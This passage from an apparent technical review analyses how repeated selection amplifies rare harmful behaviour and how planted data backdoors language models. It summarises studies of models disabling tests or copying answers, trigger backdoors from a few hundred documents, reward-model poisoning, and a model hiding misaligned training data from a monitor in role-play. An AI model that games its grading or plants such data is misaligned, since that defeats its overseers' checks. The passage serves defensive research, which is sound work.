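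The demonstrations probably caused the hacking, because only two of eight models learned to hack without them, and neither of those two was later trained on them. The hacking methods also suggest this. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no demonstrations, changed the target number to one it could reach. But susceptibility varied widely. Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after training on the demonstrations, and Llama3.2-3B's stayed below 20%.

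A higher share of hacks in the data partly overcame this resistance. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 demonstrations each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama3.2-3B ended at about 80% hacks in every case, so its amplification factor fell from 16 to 4 as the starting share rose. With 5% hacks in the data, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached 45% to 52%. The amplification factor varied with both the model and the starting share, so an auditor couldn't apply one model's factor to another.

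*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on tasks that leave shortcuts open, such as searching logs and building data pipelines. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file with the precomputed answers and copied them. The two DeepSeek models had the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mostly from examples, took such shortcuts 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight into reinforcement learning, took them 13.9% of the time.

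The two models differ in all their training after pretraining, so comparing them is not a true before-and-after measurement. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, so the 0.6% may come from a single incident, and the apparent 23-fold difference is very uncertain. Among the 13 models that Thaman tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts. Some models with rates near zero did take shortcuts on versions of the tasks that were harder to solve honestly.

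### What interrupts the multiplication

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain from each round of selection is proportional to the variance of e^r among the model's outputs, so progress stops when all outputs score alike. Zhao and colleagues saw some loss of variety in their model's answers. As the model became more accurate on single answers, the chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct fell slightly. Losing variety stops the amplification but doesn't reverse it. If only harmful outputs remain, further selection with the same reward can't remove them because there are no alternatives to select.

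Reward hacking can also level off before it becomes dominant. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained on easier programming problems took longer to learn to hack and ended up hacking less. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the rate.

Imperfect copying usually weakens the effect but may not prevent it. Suppose each new model in the best-of-32 example produces the harm only half as often as it appears in the winning answers the model was trained on. The worst-case share after three rounds is then 28% instead of 96%. A small training set may also contain no harmful answers by chance. After one round, at most 0.32% of the winning answers are harmful, so a set of 300 has at least a 38% chance of containing none.

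Developers may even prefer partial copies. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends only ten training steps when a student model copies an improved teacher. The student did not fully match the teacher, but repeating these partial copies gave better results in the long run. Because each copy is partial, the n^k rule overstates the selection in this process.

Restarting from the base model seems to help as well. Zhao and colleagues tried expert iteration, in which the latest model writes 64 answers to each problem and the correct ones become training data. They trained the original base model on this data each round, and the styles shifted only mildly. If the model learned to copy its training data exactly, the starting point would make no difference, but a short round of training probably leaves the model close to where it began. Expert iteration was also less accurate than ordinary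 reinforcement learning.

When Zhao and colleagues raised the KL penalty tenfold, some answers were still in prose, although most were in code, and the final accuracy was about the same as with the weaker penalty.

Changing the reward between rounds can stop the growth or reverse it. If the first reward ranks a lie above everything else and the second ranks it at the median, a second round of best-of-32 practically eliminates it. A new reward model that overrates the same harmful behaviour won't stop the growth, so raters need to see examples of the harm before the next round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that if some people deliberately select outputs that users don't want, the average reward may swing up and down instead of rising to its maximum.

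Mixing original data into every round is the only one of these measures with a proven limit that holds for any number of rounds. Let f be the share of selected outputs in the training data, with the rest drawn from the base policy's distribution. If each selection multiplies probabilities by at most n, and f is below 1/n, the total amplification factor never exceeds

(1 − f) / (1 − fn)

The limit follows from the argument Ferbach and colleagues use to bound the KL divergence. With best-of-4 and a 20% share of selected outputs, harm can become at most four times as common, even after a thousand rounds. With a 50% share, f is above 1/n and the guarantee no longer holds. In the worst case, a harm that started at 1 in 10,000 then settles at about 46% of all outputs. With best-of-32, the guarantee holds only if the share of selected outputs is below about 3%, which is probably too few to improve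 the model much.

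## When harmful examples are planted on purpose

The estimates so far treat harmful examples as a by-product of recording many people. Someone who plants examples to change a model can choose the situation in which the harm occurs, which makes an average base rate misleading. They can also write examples that score well, so the scores of naturally occurring harmful examples don't predict the scores of planted ones.

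Suppose 10 of the 100,000 customer-service transcripts are planted. In each, the customer mentions a made-up order code and the agent pays a refund without checking. No other transcript contains the code. The average rate of this harm is 1 in 10,000, as in the running example, but every transcript with the code ends in a refund. A model that imitated the data perfectly would therefore pay anyone who mentioned the code. A behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature is called a backdoor, and the feature is its trigger.

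An auditor who samples 30,000 ordinary conversations will find no such refunds, because ordinary customers don't mention the code. The resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 applies only to those customers. Forecasts of the most dangerous query also fail, because the test queries don't include the trigger. The ceilings on amplification remain valid, but they depend on the base rate for each prompt. On a prompt with the trigger, that rate may already be close to 100% before any selection.

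Planted examples can also make an estimate based on scores unreliable. An auditor might find that most natural lies score near the bottom, but a filter that keeps the top tenth of examples could still keep every planted lie. The planted lies' share of the data would then rise tenfold, and the auditor has to assume that it will. If outsiders can also add to the preference data, they can change the reward model.

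### Why the number of planted documents matters more than their share

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data an attacker would have to control, which suggested that larger training sets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the training data for each included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random, that trained it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

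The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double the standard amount. They counted a backdoor as working if perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the backdoor did not work.

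| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A random sample of practical size can't rule out so few planted documents. If web documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set holds about 260 million documents, and 250 planted ones make up about 1 in a million. A sample of 300,000 documents has a 75% chance of containing none. By the 3/N rule, finding none in a sample of that size shows only that planted documents make up less than 1 in 100,000. The training set could still contain up to about 2,600 of them, ten times as many as were enough to affect these models.

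This result means that, for planted data, an auditor should check how many examples survive a filter as well as what share they make up. A filter that discards 90% of planted and ordinary documents alike has an amplification factor of 1, so it appears to do nothing about the harm. But it would cut 1,000 planted documents to 100, which was too few in these tests. A filter that keeps the top tenth of documents, including all 250 planted ones, raises the planted share tenfold, but this probably matters little because 250 were enough at the lower share.

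Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the planted share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning needed fewer planted examples. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, while still refusing the others. The number of planted examples required changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 planted examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 were enough at the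 largest size.

The number of planted examples needed is near-constant across dataset sizes, but it isn't the same for every model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, raised the number from 20 to 90.

The pretraining results also don't show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous behaviour. The behaviours tested, gibberish and a change of language, are easy to learn and measure. The researchers chose them partly because a model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text anyway, so a backdoor for harmful compliance can't be measured until after safety training. They leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking malicious actions in a particular setting, need more examples.

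### How much later clean training removes

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. They found that the speed depended on how the planted examples had been spread through the earlier data, but they could not identify a pattern. In one test, five planted batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run still left a partly working backdoor. Backdoors faded faster in fine-tuning, where Llama's had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

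Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. The defender had an advantage in this test because they knew that the planted behaviour was answering in German. Ordinary safety training similarly targets harmful compliance, but it doesn't specifically target behaviours such as praising a certain company or paying refunds for a certain code.

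Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived but backdoors for harmful compliance mostly did not. Also in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, though they did not plant theirs during pretraining.

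### Planting preferences as well as answers

Unlike the experiments above, which planted examples for the model to imitate, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) planted preferences, so that selection itself would spread the behaviour. The models are now old, but the experiment is still a clear test of how planted data and repeated selection combine. The aim was to make a language model, without any trigger, mention a chosen subject such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees in a positive or negative light, whatever the user had asked.

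The researchers planted pairs of answers in two public preference datasets. The planted pairs made up 1% of SHP, a large dataset built from Reddit votes, and 4.6% of HH-RLHF, a smaller one from Anthropic. As is common with public preference datasets, the researchers used the data both to train a reward model and to train a language model to imitate the preferred answers, including the planted ones. The language model then went through three rounds of best-of-32, training each time on the answers that the reward model scored highest.

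The researchers combined six subjects, two sentiments and two datasets to make 24 cases. They counted a case as a success if the wanted mentions became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers at the end. Eighteen of the 24 cases succeeded. In 10 of the 12 positive cases, at least 95% of the final answers contained the wanted mention. Negative mentions were much harder to spread, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

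In theory, three rounds of best-of-32 can take a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 96%, so the number of draws didn't cause the five low results. More likely, the reward models didn't rank negative mentions high enough. On HH-RLHF, reward models trained on the planted data scored a positive mention above the original human-preferred answer 95% of the time, and a negative mention above it 80% of the time.

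Ordinary tests of the reward models did not reveal the poisoning. On clean pairs from HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models agreed with people 71.8% of the time, as often as an untouched one. On SHP, the figures were 72.7% and 72.6%. The planted answers were also hard to spot by reading, because another language model had written them to resemble the answers people preferred.

### The two thresholds

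Two measurements taken before the rounds of selection separated most of the successes from the failures. The first is how often the language model produced the wanted mention after imitation alone. The poisoning succeeded in every case where this rate was above 5.3%. This makes sense for best-of-32, since at 5.3% there is an 82% chance that at least one of 32 samples contains the mention. At 1% the chance is 27%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.3%, so the reward model would rarely have a mention to select in the first round.

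The second measurement is how often the reward model preferred a planted answer to the one people originally chose. The poisoning failed where this accuracy was below 82.8%, with one exception. Negative mentions of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF reached 11.2% of answers with an accuracy of 71.4%.

A reward model that favours planted answers with 82.8% accuracy may not spread them, because best-of-32 requires an answer to beat 31 others. By the formula n × U^(n−1), an answer becomes more common under best-of-32 only if it ranks above about the 89th percentile of the model's own samples, and one at the 83rd percentile becomes about a tenth as common. The 82.8% can't be read directly as a percentile on this scale, because it comes from comparing planted answers with answers that people wrote or chose. Planted answers also vary in score, so some can rank high enough even when the average does not.

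Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model needs a behaviour that the language model already shows more than 5.3% of the time. If the attacker can poison only the imitation data, the reward model must already prefer the planted answers more than 82.8% of the time. Both conclusions go beyond the experiment, which always planted data in both places. The thresholds are also the dividing lines in 24 results from one language model, so an auditor shouldn't treat 5% as a safe level elsewhere.

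### Why an untouched reward model picked few planted answers

To approximate the case where only the imitation data is poisoned, the researchers reranked the poisoned language models' answers with a reward model trained on clean data. This clean reward model selected few of the wanted mentions after the imitation stage and the first round, although the poisoned reward model selected many from the same answers. The clean reward model selected many only once most of the 32 answers contained the mention.

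On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model scored the planted answers above the originally preferred answers only 22% of the time, compared with 88% for the poisoned reward models. If a reward model ranks every planted answer below every ordinary one, best-of-32 returns a planted answer only when all 32 draws are planted.

| Share of the model's answers that are planted | Share after best-of-32 with such a reward model |
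|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 99% | 72% |

Selection can undo the effect of harmful examples planted in imitation data as long as the model still gives ordinary answers fairly often, but it can do little about a backdoor that works almost every time.

On this evidence, Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least taking the reward data and the imitation data from different sources. An attacker who can tamper with only one source then controls either which answers the model gives or how they are scored, but not both. The evidence is indirect because the researchers used the clean reward model only to re-rank existing answers, and did not retrain the language model on the answers it chose. But those answers came from models that had gone through poisoned selection, so the later rounds were a harder test for the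 clean reward model than a real pipeline with separate sources would be.

### When one person reaches both stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested separate training stages on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Replacing 90 of these refusals (2%) was enough to make a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. After preference training on clean data, this compliance fell to nearly zero in all four models.

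The backdoor may have survived clean preference training, even though it appeared to be gone. The researchers then planted data with the same trigger in the preference stage too. They tried both direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, and PPO, which uses one.

| Where the planted data is | Compliance after direct preference optimisation | Compliance after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation data only | near 0% | near 0% |
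| Preference data only | 93% with 1.5% of pairs planted | near 0% even with 5% of pairs planted |
| Both | 100% with smaller shares in each | high, except in the smallest model |

The PPO results fit the rule that selection can amplify only what the policy sometimes does. If the policy refuses every time, a poisoned reward model has little harmful behaviour to reward. Poisoned imitation data trains the policy to produce that behaviour sometimes. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for the misleading result of testing each stage alone. A developer who audits the two datasets separately could pass both and still train a model with a working backdoor.

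The percentages in the table refer to datasets of different kinds and sizes, so their sum wouldn't be meaningful. The smallest model's resistance is another reason not to rely on tests of small models.

Separate data sources still help when different people poison them without coordinating, so the danger is mainly that one person reaches both. In a further test on Llama, the two training stages had different triggers. With PPO, the trigger from the imitation stage had no measurable effect on the final model, and the trigger from the preference stage had almost none. With direct preference optimisation, each trigger had some effect, but using both together was no worse than using the stronger one alone.

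Adding a stage of clean direct preference optimisation between training on the poisoned imitation data and training with the poisoned reward model also helped. It largely suppressed the backdoor, and training with the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. But a backdoor planted in that middle stage survived into PPO.

### How much preference data someone has to plant

Published estimates of how much preference data an attacker must poison differ widely. *SAFER* (2025), which looks for safety-related features inside reward models, cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through direct preference optimisation, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. A 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr found that a backdoor that worked on any harmful request after reinforcement learning required poisoning at least about 5%.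 Differences in the attacks' goals and the training methods probably explain much of the gap.

Theory partly supports the higher estimates. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which shows that an attacker who can only add pairs to a fixed preference dataset may need many of them. That result does not cover attacks that change existing labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that these can succeed by changing a small, carefully chosen subset.

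There may be no sharp line between safe and unsafe amounts of poisoned data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in a benchmark called PoisonBench, the effect of poisoning grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned preferences, and even small shares mattered. The tested models also often responded to variations of the trigger that were not in their training data. This makes a backdoor harder to describe precisely, though it may also give a tester more chances to set it off by accident.

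Most of these studies report planted pairs as a percentage of the dataset. If preference training behaves like the fine-tuning that Souly and colleagues tested, the number of planted pairs would be more informative, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on preference data across a wide range of dataset sizes.

### How clean data can strengthen planted data

In the results so far, adding clean data either made no difference or weakened the planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where planted examples that had little or no effect alone produced a backdoor once mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

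In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B was told to answer in German and wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model never answered in German after training on these lists. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without being told to answer in German. After training on the mixture, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

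| Planted behaviour | Rate with planted data only | Rate with similar clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering Michael like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading digits as 7 if they carry a white patch (a small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

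The third row is closest to the harms that concern an auditor. Its planted examples showed a model gaming a task's grading after being instructed to. Developers sometimes add such an instruction so that the model connects the cheating with the instruction and behaves well without it. When all 970 training examples were planted, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 were planted, the rate was 15.7%. With the same 20% mix but an ordinary instruction, the rate was 4.5%.

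Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the planted data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. The task is more prominent, and connecting German with it takes a smaller change to the model than connecting German with the name. German therefore doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples of the same task without German rule out the task as the cause, leaving the name as the explanation.

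The model predicts that the student will show this fraction of the planted behaviour when the trigger appears in conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P is the number of planted examples and C the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the planted task, to 1, for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 planted examples, the calculation goes as follows:

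1. With no clean data, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%.
2. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.
3. With 100,000 unrelated clean examples, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

These figures resemble the measured 0% and 72%, but the constants were chosen to show the pattern, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation. The experiments support the prediction about unrelated data more strongly. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate back to 0%. In the cheating experiment, the rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 15.7% with similar tasks.

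The formula also implies that a minimum amount of planted data is needed, no matter how much clean data there is. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted lists among 100,000 clean ones. The formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from 50,000 planted lists with no clean data.

For an auditor, the finding qualifies the advice to mix original data into every round of selection. Mixing limits the average share of harmful outputs when a model copies its data exactly, but it doesn't limit the share on prompts with a trigger, and the original data may supply the contrast that makes a trigger work. The evidence comes from small models, mostly fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights, and the rise in misalignment was modest. Pretraining and larger models remain untested.

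### Checks and defences

Screening the content of examples can't be the only defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to produce fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. The Claude model succeeded when it could practise against that monitor and had enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

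A developer who records the source of every example can cap how many each person supplies, without having to recognise which ones are harmful. The cap should be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage, because a percentage allows more examples as the dataset grows. A 0.1% cap would allow each contributor 10 examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 but 100 in a set of 100,000, and 50 to 90 were enough to plant the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo. One person may use several accounts, so a cap works better with contractors whose identity the developer has checked than with text from the open web.

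Tests should use the same data mixture and sequence of stages as the real training. Training a trial model on a suspicious dataset alone would have missed the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues found, and checking the model after one stage would have missed those that needed two stages. The trial also has to include prompts that resemble the suspicious examples, since the backdoored models behaved normally on most other prompts.

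Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing data from several sources, developers remove or standardise features that reveal where an example came from, such as a template that only one supplier uses. They have not tested this as a defence, but the German experiment supports it, because deleting the names from every prompt reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried. However, a trigger can also be an ordinary word or topic, which a developer couldn't delete without damaging the data.

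Training methods that tolerate wrong preference labels may also help. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reports that earlier methods for fixed preference datasets mostly assume random errors or a shift in the data, not deliberately flipped labels. Deliberate flips all push in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many pairs the way random errors partly do.

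When a fixed rule can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, a developer doesn't need a learned reward. Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with such a rule uses no preference labels, so there are none to poison. But the policy may already have learned planted behaviour from its imitation data, and a rule that checks only the final answer will reward that behaviour whenever the answer is correct.

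## Choosing how hard to select and what to remove first

To use these estimates, a developer has to decide what rate of harm is tolerable. Dividing that rate by the base rate gives the largest acceptable amplification factor. *Embedded Agency* gives the same rule for average error. If the reward overrates the base policy's outputs by c on average, and the developer can accept an average error of r, the quantilizer should keep the top fraction c/r of those outputs.

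For a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the ceilings allow these settings:

| Tolerated rate | Largest factor | Smallest q | Largest n | Largest βR for a reward-tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,053 | 7.0 |

A developer who relied on a KL limit alone would have to set it at about 0.0014 nats to guarantee a rate of harmful behaviour below 1 in 1,000. This limit would rule out almost any selection, since even best-of-2 can reach 0.19 nats. Repeated retraining also restricts best-of-n selection. If the rate may rise by at most a factor of 10 over three rounds, n can be only 2, because 3³ is 27.

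If the tolerated rate is no higher than the base rate, the ceiling allows no selection. The developer then has to lower the base rate or show that harmful outputs score too low for the worst case to happen.

A sample of labelled harmful outputs can show this. If the sample has 300 outputs and none scores above the 95th percentile, best-of-100 stays well within a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 30 would be too small to guarantee that. This conclusion relies on two 95% limits, one on the base rate and one on the amplification factor, so we can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

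### What harder selection gains

If rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward grows much more slowly than the ceiling on harm:

| Draws (n) | Expected reward, in standard deviations above the mean | Ceiling on the harmful share | Break-even cost of a harmful output, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.10% | 1,700 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 108 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.5% | 8.6 |

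The last column compares each row with the one above it. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 0.73 standard deviations of reward and, in the worst case, raises the rate of harmful outputs by 8.5 percentage points. The extra draws are then justified only if avoiding a harmful output is worth less than 0.73/0.085, or 8.6, standard deviations of reward. Going from one draw to 10 is justified unless avoiding a harmful output is worth more than about 1,700 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that reward measures the real value of safe outputs, so it overstates the benefit of large n.

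A quantilizer gives a slightly higher average reward for the same ceiling. The top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of a normal distribution average 1.8, 2.7 and 3.4 standard deviations above the mean.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures the gain by win rate, how often people would prefer the selected answer to an ordinary one. It studies a method that draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The reward model scores the returned answer above an ordinary one 95% of the time at M = 10 and 99.5% at M = 100, so most of the possible gain is reached by M = 10.

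Errors in the reward model can reduce the true win rate by up to M times the share of ordinary pairs that it ranks wrongly. If that share is 1%, the possible loss is 10 percentage points at M = 10. At M = 100 it is 100 points, so the guarantee is worthless. With M fixed, drawing more answers doesn't increase the possible loss, whereas under best-of-n it grows with every draw. M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method because a well-chosen n does about as well.

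### Setting the limit from labelled outputs

A developer might instead estimate the harm of several candidate policies and deploy the boldest one that looks safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn that this choice favours candidates whose risk has been underestimated by chance. Suppose ten candidates each produce harmful outputs at a rate of 2 in 1,000, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 outputs. There is a 77% chance that at least one candidate shows no harm in its test.

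Their method builds the choice into the test:

1. State a tolerated risk, and label outputs from a base policy whose risk is already acceptable.
2. Cap how many times as likely the new policy can make any output, compared with the base policy. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Start with a low cap and raise it in steps. At each step, estimate the new policy's risk by reweighting the labelled outputs, and add an allowance for one more output that does the maximum harm.
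4. Stop at the last cap before the estimate exceeds the tolerated risk.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk then stays within the tolerance, apart from an error term that is small if replacing one labelled output barely changes the cap. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecule-design task. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design constraints. Some caps led to slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model generated fewer impossible sequences.

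Those caps came from tolerances above 60%. Limiting rare harm takes far more data because of the allowance in step 3. Permitting a tenfold increase at a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10,000 labelled outputs, even if none of them is harmful. The guarantee also holds only on average across prompts, so the developer may have to recalibrate if the mix changes.

### Carey's experiments with quantilizers

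Carey tested quantilizers on human recordings of three simulated tasks. In each, the agent's reward left out part of what the designer wanted.

| Task | Recordings | Reward given to the agent | True goal | What the reward maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
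| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The Hopper recordings took Carey and a student volunteer about four hours. (Their separate counts add up to 3,735, so one of the figures is presumably a misprint.) The pinball games came from a public dataset.

Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the top-scoring fraction q of the recordings. Carey's methods section gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the given reward.

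The quantilizers achieved the true goal better than the reward maximiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. This pattern does not match the theory, because quantilizers have a useful guarantee when the reward misses harms but no benefits, and Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where that is true.

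A shortage of data may explain this. At q = 0.01, about 38 recordings remain in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the top-scoring recordings were good ones to imitate.

The size of the dataset therefore limits q as well. If good imitation takes 1,000 recordings and the developer has 10,000, q can't go below 0.1, whatever rate of harm the developer tolerates. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare harm, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 380 recordings has less than a 4% chance of containing a harmful example.

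### Removing harmful examples before ranking

A filter that catches 90% of harmful demonstrations cuts their share of the data from, for example, 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. If the base policy's rate of harmful behaviour falls by the same factor, the developer can make n about ten times larger and keep the same tolerated rate. The policy's rate may fall by less, because an imitator can do things that no demonstrator did. The developer should therefore measure it again after retraining.

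The allowed n depends heavily on the filter's recall, which is hard to measure. A filter that catches 27 of 30 test cases has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval starts at 74%. At 74% recall, the allowed n is only about four times what it would be without the filter.

Filtering can also lower the ceiling on harmful behaviour without changing how much survives selection. Suppose 90% of lies are blunt and score low, while the other 10% are smooth and score in the top 10% of outputs. A filter that catches only the blunt lies reduces the base rate of lying tenfold. But keeping only the top 10% of outputs would have discarded the blunt lies anyway, so the smooth lies survive with or without the filter.

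The order of filtering and ranking makes little difference when selection is mild, but a lot when it is extreme. Suppose all 10 harmful outputs among 100,000 rank at the very top, and the filter catches nine of them:

| Outputs kept by reward | Harmful share if the developer filters first | Harmful share if the developer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,991 |
| Top 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 |

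In the bottom right cell, ranking first leaves ten harmful outputs. The filter then removes nine, and the only output left is harmful.

With best-of-n, the developer can rank the n answers by reward and check them from the top down until one passes. This gives the same answer as filtering all n and then ranking them, without checking every one.

### Removing people who do harm repeatedly

When one person produced many of the harmful examples, removing all of that person's data can work even with a poor detector. In the customer-service example, one agent told all ten lies. A detector that catches each lie half the time, independently of the others, has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one. Removing that agent's 100 transcripts then removes all ten lies.

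False alarms add up in the same way. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts, 63% of honest agents will have at least one flag among their 100, so a single flag is far too little evidence to exclude an agent. Requiring five flags would exclude only about three of the 999 honest agents and, if the detector's recall is 90%, would still almost certainly exclude the liar.

This remedy fails when many people each do harm once, or when one person uses many accounts.

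### Correcting the reward

A developer who can't remove the harm from the data can subtract a penalty from the reward of harmful outputs. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement learning from making a behaviour more common on a given prompt:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βr) among harmful outputs ÷ average of e^(βr) among safe outputs)

If the result is negative, selection already reduces the behaviour and the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty returns the behaviour to exactly its base rate. Among all policies that don't increase the behaviour, the resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the policy training would have produced without the penalty.

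In the earlier example, all safe outputs score 1, while 99% of harmful ones score 0 and 1% score 3. At β = 1, the average of e^(βr) is about 1.2 among harmful outputs and 2.7 among safe ones, so no penalty is needed. At β = 3, the averages are about 82 and 20, and the required penalty is ln(4.1)/3, or 0.47 points. The developer therefore has to recalculate the penalty whenever β changes.

Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of compute and may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate constant. They haven't tested either version. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

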